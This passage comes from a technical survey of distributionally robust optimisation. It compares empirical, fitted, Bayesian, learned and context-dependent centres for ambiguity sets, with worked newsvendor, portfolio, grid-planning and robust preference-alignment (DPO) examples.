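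To restore the guarantee, the shop has to add a shift allowance of 6 to the radius. By the triangle inequality, a radius of $6+10=16$ covers the target after 100 days, and $6+2.5=8.5$ covers it after 1,600, each with 95% confidence. The radius stays above 6 however much data the shop collects. At a slope of 4 per unit, this keeps the certificate at least 24 above the expected cost at the centre. Simply adding an allowance to the radius doesn't work for a KL ball around the records, because KL does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

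Li and colleagues describe methods with a vanishing radius as tools against overfitting, not against substantial shifts. They also cite work by Sutter and colleagues showing that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible. The size of the allowance for shift has to come from outside the training data, for example from earlier seasons, comparable shops or an expert's judgement.

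### Regret under the target distribution

Most theory for fixed centres bounds either the cost under the source distribution or the worst-case cost over the ball. Li and colleagues, in their 2026 preprint, bound the regret under the target distribution instead. Let $\delta$ be the distance between source and target, $L$ the steepest slope of the loss, and $J_S$ and $J_T$ the lowest attainable costs under the two distributions. For bounded data they prove that, with high probability,

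$$\text{regret}\;\le\;L\max(\delta-r,0)+\Lambda_r+(J_S-J_T)+O(N^{-1/2}).$$

The first term comes from the part of the shift that lies beyond the ball. The second, $\Lambda_r$, is the most that the expected loss of the source-optimal decision can rise when the source is replaced by a distribution within $r$ of it. A larger radius reduces the first term and increases the second. For a decision based on the sample average alone, the bound has $L\delta$ in place of these two terms. The sampling error shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$ in any dimension, because the proof compares expected losses and does not require the empirical distribution to be close to the source.

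A robust decision doesn't always improve this bound. If the worst case can raise the loss at its full slope, then $\Lambda_r=Lr$ and the first two terms add up to $L\max(\delta,r)$, which is never below $L\delta$. This happens in the newsvendor problem when demand has no upper limit, and the order then doesn't depend on the radius. A ball around the training data can improve the bound only if something, such as a limit on demand, keeps the worst case from raising the loss at its full slope.

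Li and colleagues tested the theory on a seller of two products with shortage costs of 3 and 5 per unit, an overstock cost of 1 and a shared capacity of 105. Mean demand was 50 for each product before the shift. They centred the ball on a normal distribution fitted to the source sample and admitted only normal distributions with the same covariance, since an unrestricted type-1 ball would have left the order unchanged. They set the radius to the true size of the shift but gave the method no information about its direction.

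Across 500 random shift directions, the robust order moved stock towards the second product, whose shortages cost more. This helped when demand for that product rose and hurt when demand for the first rose, but the gains were larger than the losses. The advantage over the ordinary order grew with the size of the shift. In a second test, the direction was known but the size was misjudged, and the result depended on whether the shift favoured the second product. When demand rose mainly for the first, a radius well above the true shift made the robust order worse than the ordinary one.

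They also compared the method with robust satisficing, which keeps the empirical centre but has no radius. The decision-maker sets an acceptable cost, then minimises how much expected cost can exceed it per unit of distance from the centre. In a problem with ten stores, where demand rose by a total distance of 4, both methods generally beat the ordinary decision when the analyst underestimated the shift. Satisficing was the cheaper of the two when the underestimate was large. When the analyst overestimated the shift and advance stock cost only 5 a unit, against 30 for an emergency order, the ball led to far too much stock and cost substantially more than the ordinary decision.

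### Preference data as the centre

A larger example is fitting a language model to human preferences. Developers collect comparisons, each with a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on these comparisons without first building a separate model of the preferences. It scores each response by the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under a frozen reference model. The loss is $\ln(1+e^{-\beta h})$, where $h$ is the preferred response's score minus the other's and $\beta$ here is a positive scale. The loss is small when training has favoured the preferred response over the other.

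The people who use the model may not share the preferences of those who labelled the data. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore put a ball around the empirical distribution of the comparisons and train against the worst distribution in it. Their KL version, KLDPO, computes the loss of every comparison and weights each one in proportion to

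$$\exp\!\big((\text{its loss}-\text{average loss})/\tau\big).$$

A smaller $\tau$ corresponds to a larger ball. At $\tau=0.005$, one of the settings for the larger models, the formula gives a comparison whose loss is 0.05 above average about 22,000 times the weight of one with average loss. Training then concentrates on the comparisons that the model fits worst, though it can't use a preference that is absent from the data.

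The Wasserstein version, WDPO, approximates the worst-case loss over the ball by adding a penalty for losses that change steeply when a comparison changes slightly. The theorem that justifies this approximation applies to a radius that shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$, the scale of sampling error. It does not show that the approximation holds for a ball large enough to cover a lasting shift.

In their most direct test of shift, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, on artificial preferences that gave a weight of 0.1 to expressing anger and 0.9 to expressing fear. They then evaluated it with increasing weight on anger. DPO did best near the training mixture and got worse as the weights moved away from it, while both robust versions stayed roughly level and overtook DPO. One would expect this pattern if protecting against shift lowers performance when there is no shift.

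They also trained Llama models on preferences generated by a reward model and scored them on six public benchmarks. The table shows the scores on four of these as fractions of the maximum.

| Model and method | Following instructions (IFEval) | Mathematics (MATH) | Multistep reasoning (MUSR) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
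| 3 billion, KLDPO, $\tau=0.005$ | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion, WDPO | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 8 billion parameters, DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 8 billion, KLDPO, $\tau=0.005$ | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| 8 billion, KLDPO, $\tau=0.01$ | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

KLDPO greatly improved instruction following and mathematics, but the larger model lost 8 to 10 points in multistep reasoning. WDPO made little difference outside instruction following. These benchmarks measure ability rather than agreement with a new group of users, so they are weaker evidence about preference shift than the emotion test. All the methods learned from the same comparisons, so the experiments don't test whether a different centre would have done better.

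The robust method also has a weaker convergence guarantee than DPO. For a simple class of models, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the robust parameters falls at least as fast as $N^{-1/4}$, compared with $N^{-1/2}$ for DPO. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data for the robust method and 4 times as much for DPO. Whether a better analysis would close the gap is an open question.

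The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the empirical preference distribution as the usual centre for this kind of training. Papers disagree mainly about which part of the data should vary around it. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) protects against changes in the prompts. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) varies only the preference labels, arguing that more data will remove uncertainty about the distribution of prompts and responses but not the noise in human judgement. *TPO* (2026), an October preprint, objects that earlier methods do not cover shifts between groups, between prompts and in preferences under a single objective.

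Two methods with the same centre and a similar radius can thus protect against quite different changes. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the ground cost may not match people's judgements of which responses are similar, and that the labels may be systematically wrong. If the labels are systematically wrong, the centre is in the wrong place, and more labels of the same kind will not correct this.

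### Reasons to keep the centre fixed

The first practical advantage of a fixed centre is that it is easy to audit. Every point in it is a dated record, so anyone with the file can recompute the centre, the certificate and the order. An auditor can also see how much depends on one record. In the ten-day example, the single busy day accounts for 8 of the average cost of 14. The worst case is almost as easy to inspect. Gao and Kleywegt show that if a worst-case distribution exists, there is one that moves each record to a single new value, except for at most one record, which it splits between two values. The auditor can list these moves and judge whether they are plausible. With a learned centre, the auditor would also have to check the model, its training and every later update.

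A fixed centre is also stable. If someone corrects one record among 1,000 by 20 units, the centre moves by at most 0.02 and the shop's certificate changes by at most 0.08. Between corrections, the order changes only when the shop changes its costs, its constraints or its radius. A supplier can therefore plan around the order, and a certificate that a manager approved in March still applies in May.

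The empirical centre also gives the shop a simple way to adjust its caution. Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, give the sample average a weight of $1-\theta$ and the worst case a weight of $\theta$, which is equivalent to mixing the empirical distribution with each member of an ambiguity set. They prove that the resulting sets grow steadily with $\theta$ exactly when the original set contains every mixture of the empirical distribution with one of its members. A ball around the records meets this condition, but with a ball around a distant forecast, raising $\theta$ would drop some distributions while adding others, so a higher setting would not always give more protection. They also show that, under mild assumptions, some $\theta$ makes the optimal value an unbiased estimate of the true lowest cost, which the sample average tends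 to understate.

Finally, data that arrives after the cut-off date cannot move the centre. A broken till or a run of false orders in June does not affect an ambiguity set built from records that closed in March. However, a real change in demand does not move the centre either, and errors already in the records remain until someone finds them. The case for a fixed centre is strongest where the shop can check its records carefully and has independent grounds for assuming a limit on how far demand can move.

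## Probability models fitted to the training data

The shop can also fit a probability model to its records and put the ball around the model. Its ten days have mean 96 and standard deviation 12, and the normal distribution with those values has its 0.8 quantile at 106. The order therefore rises from 100 to 106 before the shop has chosen a radius. The normal distribution also gives a probability of about 2.3% to demand above 120, the highest on record. A KL ball around it therefore allows for such days, unlike one around the records.

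### Sampling error and model error

A model with few parameters makes better use of a short record, provided its shape is right. If demand is normal and the sample is large, the 0.8 quantile of recorded daily demand has about 1.5 times the variance of the 0.8 quantile of a fitted normal curve. The ratio rises to about 3.8 at the 0.99 quantile, where observations are sparse, so a fitted model helps most when the decision depends on rare events.

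Suppose customers buy only in lots of 20, and the recorded proportions of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 are the true probabilities. As records accumulate, the empirical distribution converges to the true one, and a shop using it orders 100 at an average cost of 14. The fitted curve converges to one with mean 96 and standard deviation 12, at a Wasserstein distance of about 5.2 from the true distribution. A shop using this curve keeps ordering 106, at an average cost of about 17, however many days it records.

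The misspecification floor is the distance between the target distribution and the nearest member of the model class. More data cannot remove it. If the fitting method selects a member other than the nearest one, the remaining error is larger than the floor. Lowering the floor requires a richer class or a correction for the model's systematic errors.

### Three parts of the centre's error

Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2022), in *Hedging Complexity in Generalization via a Parametric Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework*, centre the ball on a member of a parametric family, such as the normal distributions. Write $P$ for the target, $P_{\theta^*}$ for the member that the fitting method would reach with unlimited data, $P_{\hat\theta}$ for the member it reaches with $n$ observations, and $\hat P_m$ for the $m$ simulated scenarios that the solver uses in place of $P_{\hat\theta}$. By the triangle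 inequality,

$$W(P,\hat P_m)\;\le\;\underbrace{W(P,P_{\theta^*})}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{W(P_{\theta^*},P_{\hat\theta})}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{W(P_{\hat\theta},\hat P_m)}_{\text{scenario sampling}}.$$

More data reduces only the estimation error, and more simulation reduces only the scenario-sampling error. Only a better model class reduces the approximation error, and a richer class usually has more parameters to estimate. The radius of 12.3 in the earlier shop example covered only estimation and scenario-sampling errors, because that example assumed demand was normal.

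The gain in estimation is largest when there are many uncertain quantities. For a normal model with known covariance and $m$ replaced by the exact curve, Iyengar and colleagues bound the estimation error by a multiple of $\sqrt{D/n}$, where $D$ is the number of uncertain quantities. Halving this bound takes four times the data in any dimension, whereas an empirical centre needed 1,024 times the data for the same reduction with ten products.

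Part of that burden shifts to computation, because keeping the simulated scenarios within a given Wasserstein distance of the fitted model may require a number of scenarios that grows exponentially with $D$. Iyengar and colleagues also prove a bound without this exponential growth. When the approximation error is negligible, the number of scenarios required by this bound grows roughly as $n^3$ under the Wasserstein distance, and faster for more complicated loss functions. Their experiments mostly use 50 scenarios per observation. Simulating more scenarios is still easier than collecting more data, since the shop has to wait for real days to pass.

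KL divergence requires a separate argument because it does not satisfy the triangle inequality. For some KL-based centres, Iyengar and colleagues use existing results that bound the divergence by an approximation term plus an estimation term. No such bound is useful for the simulated scenarios, because a finite list of scenarios is at infinite KL divergence from a continuous target.

### What the ball adds to a fitted model

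A shop could use the fitted model alone, without a ball around it. Iyengar and colleagues compare regret bounds for the two choices. Let $\Delta$ be a bound on the centre's error that holds with high probability. Under the type-1 Wasserstein distance, the regret without a ball is at most $2\Delta$ times the steepest slope of the loss over *all* decisions. With a ball of radius $\Delta$, the bound uses the steepest slope at the best decision instead. The ball doesn't improve the bound for the newsvendor, because the steepest slope of the loss is 4 for every order. It can improve the bound for a portfolio a lot if some of the allowed holdings are extreme and the best ones are moderate.

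They also compare the bound for a parametric centre with the bounds for an empirical one. The parametric centre is better for small samples when the model is simple and the loss is complicated. Beyond some sample size the empirical centre is better, because its error goes to zero while the model's approximation error remains. That sample size is smaller when the model fits badly. They suggest using cross-validation to choose between the two.

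Their tests on real stock returns show both effects. The investor wants returns to at least meet a target, and the table gives the average squared shortfall on later data. The Beta model confines each return to a fixed range.

| Assets | Records alone | Records with ball | Normal alone | Normal with ball | Beta alone | Beta with ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 portfolios | 28.9 | 28.0 | 28.8 | 27.9 | 35.9 | 35.8 |
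| 10 industries | 36.3 | 33.4 | 35.4 | 31.9 | 31.3 | 30.6 |
| 25 portfolios | 60.9 | 53.4 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 37.6 | 36.9 |
| 30 industries | 210.1 | 195.1 | 84.6 | 62.1 | 35.3 | 34.3 |

With 30 industries, moving the centre from the records to the Beta model cut the shortfall from 195 to 34, while adding a ball around the Beta model reduced it by only 1. The ball helped the normal model more, since that model left more room for improvement. With six portfolios, the Beta model was the worst choice, and adding a ball did not change that.

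### Bayesian centres

A single fitted curve ignores the uncertainty in its parameters. A Bayesian analysis starts with prior probabilities for the parameters and updates them with the data to get posterior probabilities. Suppose the shop knows that the standard deviation is 20, has observed four summer periods, and has no prior view of the mean. Averaging the possible normal curves, weighted by their posterior probabilities, gives the posterior predictive distribution, whose standard deviation is $20\sqrt{1+1/4}\approx22.4$. The shop then orders 18.8 above its sample mean instead of 16.8. The extra stock protects against an error in the estimated mean, but it saves only about 0.1 a day on average.

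Shapiro, Zhou and Lin (2021), in *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, add protection against a wrong shape. Theirs is the average over several balls mentioned earlier, with one ball for each parameter value $\theta$ and the posterior supplying the weights:

$$\min_x\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[\max_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,P_\theta)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(x,\xi)]\Big].$$

For a small radius $r$, the inner maximum is approximately the expected cost under $P_\theta$ plus $\sqrt{2r}$ times the standard deviation of the cost. A radius of 0.02 adds about a fifth of a standard deviation, so the method favours decisions whose cost varies less.

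If the true distribution lies outside the model family, misspecification still puts a lower limit on the error. Shapiro and colleagues prove that the posterior then concentrates on the member of the family with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, so a narrow posterior is not evidence that the family is correctly specified.

In *Decision Making under the Exponential Family*, Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2024) look for a single worst case instead of averaging many. They build one version of the ambiguity set from the posterior predictive distribution and another from an expectation over the posterior. Under suitable conditions, both reduce to a single-stage optimisation problem. They report better results than the earlier Bayesian method on a newsvendor problem, and similar robustness with faster solutions on a portfolio problem.

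### What the radius means when the model is wrong

If the model family is correct, the radius of a KL ball can correspond to a confidence level. *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint* (Ma, Leung and colleagues, 2019) cites the standard result that $2N$ times the divergence between a target and a centre from the same family approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom for each estimated parameter. With one estimated parameter, the 95% radius is about $1.92/N$. For 25 summer periods this gives 0.077, the radius used earlier for the shop's updated KL ball.

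If the shop assumes a standard deviation of 20 when the true value is 25, the target is at a KL divergence of 0.058 from the centre even when the mean is right. At $N=25$, the shop reports 95% confidence, but the ball contains the target for only about 56% of samples. The radius shrinks as the shop collects more data. From $N=34$ onwards it is below 0.058, so the ball never contains the target, though the shop still reports 95% confidence.

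Ma and colleagues consider it too strong to assume a correct family for real financial data, and warn that a wrong centre can make the confidence level meaningless. They propose explaining the radius through a limit on losses instead. In their illustration, a radius of 0.01 corresponds to requiring at most a 2% probability that a portfolio's return falls below −13%. A manager can understand that limit more easily than a divergence. But the 2% is a probability under the centre, so expressing the radius this way does not restore coverage.

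### A KL ball around a learned density

The centre can also be a generative model, which learns to produce new scenarios that resemble the records. In the October preprint *Adaptive Scenario Generation for KL-DRO Around a Learned Density Model*, Brenner and Amin (2026) put a KL ball around such a model. Their models convert standard normal noise $z$ into a scenario. One is a normalising flow, a neural network that reshapes the noise through a chain of reversible steps.

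They study two-stage problems, in which a planner commits to a decision, sees the outcome and then makes costly corrections. Each scenario adds a copy of the correction problem, so the solver can handle only a small number. An independent sample of that size would probably miss the rare scenarios that determine the worst case. Brenner and Amin therefore direct the sampling towards them:

1. Take the current decision, draw $M$ scenarios from the model, and compute the decision's cost $Q_i$ in each.
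2. Weight each scenario in proportion to $e^{Q_i/\lambda}$, the form that the worst case in a KL ball takes when the objective is expected cost. Choose $\lambda$ so that the weighted sample has a set divergence, the reference radius, from the unweighted one.
3. Draw a small batch of scenarios. The simpler version resamples the $M$ candidates according to these weights. The other version fits a normal distribution to the weighted noise values and mixes it with the original noise distribution. It then draws new noise from the mixture, which can produce scenarios more extreme than any of the candidates.
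4. Give each new scenario an importance weight. If the sampler draws a scenario 25 times as often as the model would, its weight is 1/25.
5. Add the batch to the scenarios already held, rescale the weights so that they sum to one, and solve the robust problem with radius $\rho$. The solution is the next decision, and the loop starts again.

Without the importance weights, the centre would be the sampler's deliberately pessimistic distribution instead of the fitted model. The reference radius controls which scenarios enter the problem, while $\rho$ controls how strongly the planner hedges. With $\rho=0$, the planner still uses directed sampling but has no ambiguity ball around the centre.

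### The newsvendor with 16 and 128 records

In the first experiment, a retailer orders five products at 1 per unit. Each lost sale costs 100, and each leftover unit recovers 0.25. The retailer can also serve a customer from the stock of a neighbouring product at a penalty of 0.5. The objective weights the expected cost by 0.75 and the average cost in the worst tenth of cases by 0.25. For a single product, minimising expected cost alone would mean ordering about the 0.99 quantile of demand. With 16 records, that quantile lies above the largest recorded demand 85% of the time.

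Brenner and Amin constructed the true distribution here, so they know it. Log demand is a mixture of two normal distributions, one for ordinary periods and one for the 5% of periods in which a shock raises demand for every product. Their results without a ball or a shift separate the three errors fairly well. The table shows the median excess over the lowest attainable cost.

| Centre, with $\rho=0$ | 16 records | 32 | 64 | 128 |
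|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 184% | 87% | 38% | 15% |
| Normal | 115% | 93% | 90% | 81% |
| Log-normal | 48% | 37% | 35% | 29% |
| Log-normal mixture (the correct family) | 41% | 30% | 22% | 13% |
| True distribution, simulated | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The last row has no approximation or estimation error, so its 3% comes from using a limited set of scenarios. The correct family improves steadily because most of its error is estimation error. The normal model barely improves after 32 observations because misspecification puts a floor under its error. The log-normal model is also misspecified, though less so, and is far better than the records at 16 observations but worse at 128.

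Brenner and Amin then changed the distribution after the methods had made their decisions, in four ways:

- **Level:** demand for every product rises by about 42%.
- **Tail:** shocks become much more variable, while average demand stays the same.
- **Support:** a new kind of shock appears, mainly affecting the two products that the old shocks barely touched.
- **Coincidence:** the records contain shocks to one product at a time, but the new shocks hit all products together. Each product's own distribution does not change.

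The setting for each method is the largest one whose cost in ordinary conditions stayed within 5 percentage points of the non-robust decision's cost. It was chosen on separate records, without using the shifted distribution. The figures are again median excess costs in per cent, from 300 records of each size. The learned centres in this table use a single round of the sampler that draws new noise.

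| Method | 16: level | 16: tail | 16: support | 16: coincidence | 128: level | 128: tail | 128: support | 128: coincidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records, no ball | 643 | 154 | 434 | 244 | 129 | 88 | 98 | 39 |
| Records, KL ball | 647 | 155 | 435 | 227 | 141 | 89 | 111 | 39 |
| Records, Wasserstein ball | 80 | 39 | 92 | 154 | 24 | 45 | 30 | 18 |
| Records moved by transport, KL ball | 88 | 43 | 99 | 159 | 45 | 57 | 44 | 25 |
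| Log-normal, KL ball | 52 | 52 | 47 | 31 | 35 | 56 | 35 | 15 |
| Flow, KL ball | 52 | 52 | 43 | 33 | 41 | 58 | 35 | 18 |

A KL ball around the records barely helped because it cannot include demand above the recorded maximum. With 16 records, the learned centres did best under every shift except the tail shift, where the Wasserstein ball did best. Their advantage was greatest under the coincidence shift. A fitted log-normal distribution gives some probability to simultaneous shocks, whereas a Wasserstein ball includes them only by moving several products' demand at once.

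With 128 records, the Wasserstein ball led under the level and tail shifts and was slightly ahead under the support shift. The log-normal centre kept a small lead over it under the coincidence shift. A Gaussian copula, which combines fitted correlations with each product's recorded range of demand, had the lowest excess under that shift, 10%, but its excess was 126% with 16 records.

The excess cost in ordinary conditions that came with protection changed in a similar way. To halve the non-robust decision's excess cost under the level shift with 16 records, the log-normal centre had to incur an excess cost of 21% in ordinary conditions, and the Wasserstein ball 55%. With 128 records, the figures were 9% and 12%. Under the tail shift with 128 records, the Wasserstein ball halved the excess cost at an excess of 42% in ordinary conditions, but neither the log-normal centre nor the flow halved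 it at any setting.

These results don't support using neural networks with very short records. With 16 records, cross-validation always stopped the flow's training before the first step, leaving it as the log-normal distribution it starts from. The sampler mattered more. For the same number of cost evaluations, drawing new noise gave between a sixth and a half of the excess cost that resampling gave under the level and support shifts. This held for every model of log demand except the copula. Only about four of the 356 ordinary draws exceeded a given product's 99th percentile.

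### Planning the Texas grid

In the second experiment, a planner chooses wind, solar, gas, battery and transmission capacity for 20 zones of the Texas grid. Each scenario is one day, described by 1,440 hourly values for demand and renewable output. Unserved demand costs $10,000 per megawatt-hour, so a few days of high demand and weak renewable output account for most of the risk. Brenner and Amin trained on data from 2001 to 2010. They scored each plan under ordinary conditions, using data from 2011–2014, and under shifted conditions, using data from 2020, the year with the most extreme demand.

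The main competing method also uses directed sampling and a KL ball, but creates new scenarios by moving recorded days towards higher cost. The table gives the median annual cost in 2020, in billions of dollars. The ranges cover five settings of the two radii, including two with $\rho=0$.

| Method | Half a year of data | Five years of data |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | 33.1–33.9 | 32.6–33.5 |
| Recorded days moved by transport | 36.0–40.6 | 33.1–35.2 |
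| Recorded days with directed sampling | 47.5–57.0 | 37.1–46.3 |
| Wasserstein ball around recorded days | 41.4 | 38.5 |
| Recorded days alone | 97.1 | 88.0 |

With half a year of data, the flow cost $2.3–6.5 billion a year less than the transport-based scenarios at the same settings. It was cheaper for 7 to 9 of the 10 training records, depending on the setting, and the difference was statistically significant at four of the five settings. With five years of data, the saving fell to $0.07–0.76 billion, and the flow was cheaper in three or four of the five blocks of data. Five blocks are too few for the test to find a significant difference. In ordinary conditions, the two methods cost about the same with half a year of data, but with a year or more, the flow cost up to $0.45 billion more.

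On the worst days of 2020, demand stayed within the earlier range but coincided with weak renewable output across many zones. Even half a year of data contained this pattern, and the flow reproduced it. Transport instead raised demand zone by zone, and its largest setting produced days with system demand up to 2.4 times the 2001–2010 maximum. A planner who prepares for such days pays for capacity that may never be needed.

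Much of the flow's advantage came from its scenarios rather than the ambiguity ball. With half a year of data, its 2020 cost was 33.6–33.9 at $\rho=0$ and 33.1–33.2 with a positive radius. A seasonal Gaussian copula came close to the flow at most settings, so the neural network added little. Both models also generated extreme days too often. With half a year of data, the flow produced days above the decade's 99th percentile of peak net load about 2.1 times as often as they occurred. These extra extreme days may have helped in 2020.

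The 2020 result is not a fully out-of-sample test either. Brenner and Amin acknowledge that they chose the radii and parts of the models after comparing results on the evaluation days, including those of 2020.

### No finite-sample guarantee

Brenner and Amin state that a ball around a learned centre lacks the finite-sample guarantees of a ball around the records. The radius needed to contain the target depends on the model's misspecification, which cannot be determined from the records, so they choose $\rho$ empirically. They also do not prove that the loop converges to the best plan.

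In the grid study, both models convert their noise back to the recorded range of each variable, so before a light smoothing step no zone's demand can exceed its recorded maximum. A target distribution with higher demand could therefore lie outside the KL ball around either model, however large the radius.

The log-normal centre in the newsvendor problem has the opposite difficulty, because its exact certificate is infinite at any positive radius. The worst-case cost over a KL ball is finite only if $\mathbb{E}[e^{Q/\lambda}]$ is finite for some $\lambda$, and with log-normal demand and a fixed cost per lost sale, this expectation is infinite for every $\lambda$. The solver returns a finite value only because its 100 scenarios include a largest demand, and the certificate would grow without limit as scenarios were added. For this reason, Ma and colleagues use KL only for light-tailed distributions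 and use the Cressie–Read family of divergences when tails are heavy.

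## Centres that depend on the observed context

The centres so far describe demand on a day about which the shop knows nothing in particular. Before ordering, however, it usually knows something about tomorrow, such as the weekday or the temperature forecast. Papers call such facts features or covariates, and together they form the context $c$. The target is then the conditional distribution of demand given that context, and the shop would like to solve

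$$\min_x\;\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x,\xi)\mid C=c].$$

The records contain few days with exactly tomorrow's context, and often none, so the shop can't simply use the empirical distribution of those days as the centre. It has to build the centre using days with other contexts.

Suppose the shop also noted the temperature on its ten days.

| Temperature (°C) | 8 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 14 | 14 | 16 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
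|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 80 | 80 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 120 |

### Weighting past days by similarity

The first construction keeps the recorded demands and gives more weight to days that resemble tomorrow. *Generalization Bounds for Contextual Stochastic Optimization using Kernel Regression* (2024) describes the usual weighting scheme, which statisticians call Nadaraya–Watson regression. Day $i$, with context $c_i$, receives the weight

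$$w_i=\frac{K\big((c-c_i)/h\big)}{\sum_j K\big((c-c_j)/h\big)},$$

where the kernel $K$ is a function that is large for similar days and small or zero for dissimilar ones. The bandwidth $h$ sets how similar a day has to be. The simplest kernel gives equal weight to every day within $h$ of tomorrow and none to the rest. *Distributionally Robust Prescriptive Analytics with Wasserstein Distance* (2021) puts a Wasserstein ball around the weighted distribution and bounds the distance from this centre to the target.

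If the forecast is 18°C and the bandwidth is 4 degrees, six days count. Five had a demand of 100 and one had 120, so the order is 100. With a bandwidth of 2 degrees, only four days count, and the order rises to 120 because the busy day now has a weight of a quarter. The days in the wider window average only 16.3°C, so they probably understate demand at 18°C. The days in the narrower window are closer to tomorrow's temperature, but the order then depends on one day.

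Extra features make this trade-off harder because fewer past days match tomorrow on all of them. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (preprint, July 2026), the squared error of such an estimate can fall no faster than $N^{-2/(D+2)}$ in the worst case, where $D$ is the number of features. Halving the unsquared error therefore takes $2^{D+2}$ times as much data, or 8 times for temperature alone and 4,096 times for ten features.

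### Adding past errors to tomorrow's prediction

The second construction uses every past day, however different its context. Kannan, Bayraksan and Luedtke (2020), in *Residuals-based distributionally robust optimization with covariate information*, assume demand is a function of the context plus a random error, $\xi=f(c)+\varepsilon$. They estimate the function by regression and compute each past day's residual, which is actual demand minus the fitted value. Adding each residual separately to tomorrow's prediction gives $n$ equally likely demands, which form the centre. If a value is impossible, such as a negative demand, they replace it with the nearest possible one.

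For the shop, least squares predicts a demand of $54+3c$ at temperature $c$, with residuals between −10 and 10. At 18°C the prediction is 108, and the centre consists of ten values from 98 to 118. The shop orders the eighth smallest, which is 112. Most of these values never occurred in the records, so even a KL ball around this centre can include new demands.

Kannan and colleagues prove a guarantee for this method under four main assumptions. The errors have the same distribution in every context. The regression class contains the true function $f$. The errors are independent across days and have light tails. Finally, the regression method comes with a bound $\kappa$ on its own error that holds with a known probability. The certificate is then valid with probability at least $1-\alpha$ if the radius is

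$$\zeta=2\kappa(\alpha/4,c)+\kappa'(\alpha).$$

The regression error appears twice because each value in the centre combines two estimates: tomorrow's prediction and the fitted value for the day that supplied the residual. The second term, $\kappa'$, covers the sampling error from having only $n$ residuals. With least squares, $\kappa$ shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$. With regression methods that assume no particular shape, $\kappa$ usually shrinks much more slowly when there are many features.

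This guarantee holds separately for almost every context, which is stronger than holding on average across contexts. But the formula contains unknown constants and often gives too large a radius, so Kannan and colleagues also study cross-validation. Cross-validation is harder with context than without it because the shop has no sample from tomorrow's conditional distribution on which to test a radius.

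Residuals can also be too small, because the regression was fitted to the same days. The shop's line misses demand on the 20°C day by 6, but a line fitted without that day would miss it by 10. Kannan and colleagues suggest using these leave-one-out residuals when data are scarce.

The assumption that errors have the same spread in every context also matters. If demand varies more on hot days than on cool ones, a hot-day centre that uses errors from cool days will be too narrow. A separate paper by the same researchers lets the spread of the errors depend on the context. The misspecification floor remains if the regression class is wrong, but in the researchers' experiments a ball around the residual-based centre still helped in that case when data were limited.

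### A forecast outside the recorded range

Now suppose the forecast is 26°C, 6 degrees above the hottest day on record. With a bandwidth of 4 degrees, the similarity method has no days to use. A smooth kernel with weights proportional to $e^{-d^2/8}$, where $d$ is the difference in degrees, would put 97% of the weight on the 20°C day. Extrapolating the regression line gives 132, and the residual-based order is 136.

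We cannot tell from the records whether demand keeps rising by 3 per degree above 20°C. If it does, an order of 136 is about right. If demand stops rising at 20°C, the centre is 18 too high and ordering 136 costs 22 a day, compared with 8 for the best order, 118. Even then, ignoring the temperature and ordering 100 would cost 56 a day.

*Contextual Optimization under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Chen and Wang, 2024) studies this problem more generally. Under covariate shift, contexts occur with different frequencies in use than in the training data, but the distribution of the outcome given the context stays the same. For example, an agency faces covariate shift when it allocates resources to a whole population using a survey that over-represents young people. Standard corrections need a sample of contexts from the target population, but the decision-maker here sees only one.

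Wang and colleagues expect similarity weighting to do well where past cases are plentiful and a parametric model to do better where they are sparse. They therefore build a Wasserstein ball around each of the two estimates and use the intersection as the ambiguity set. The radii depend on the context, so the similarity ball can grow where there are few similar cases.

The two radii have to be large enough for the balls to overlap. At 26°C, a bandwidth of 6 degrees puts all of the similarity centre's mass on 120. This centre is 12 away from the residual-based centre, so no distribution is admissible if the radii add up to less than 12. The intersection contains the target only if both balls do, so if each ball contains it with probability 97.5%, the intersection does with probability at least 95%.

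### Correcting a forecast with held-out outcomes

Many organisations have a forecasting model that they cannot or do not want to retrain. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026; October preprint) uses held-out outcomes to correct such a model's predictive distribution without changing the model.

Let $F(y\mid c)$ be the probability that the forecast gives to a demand of $y$ or less. For each held-out day, the method computes $u=F(y\mid c)$ at the demand that occurred. If the forecast is right, $u$ is 0.8 or less on 80% of days, 0.5 or less on half of them, and so on. Let $G_c(u)$ be the true proportion at each level. The true distribution function is then $G_c(F(y\mid c))$, and the correction is the map

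$$T(y)=F^{-1}\big(G_c^{-1}(F(y\mid c))\mid c\big).$$

In the earlier example, the shop's forecast is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, but demand now has mean 120. The 0.8 quantile, which determines the order, changes as follows:

1. The forecast's 0.8 quantile is 117.
2. On comparable held-out days, demand is 117 or less only 44% of the time, so $G_c(0.8)=0.44$.
3. The level that demand respects 80% of the time is 0.967, so $G_c^{-1}(0.8)=0.967$.
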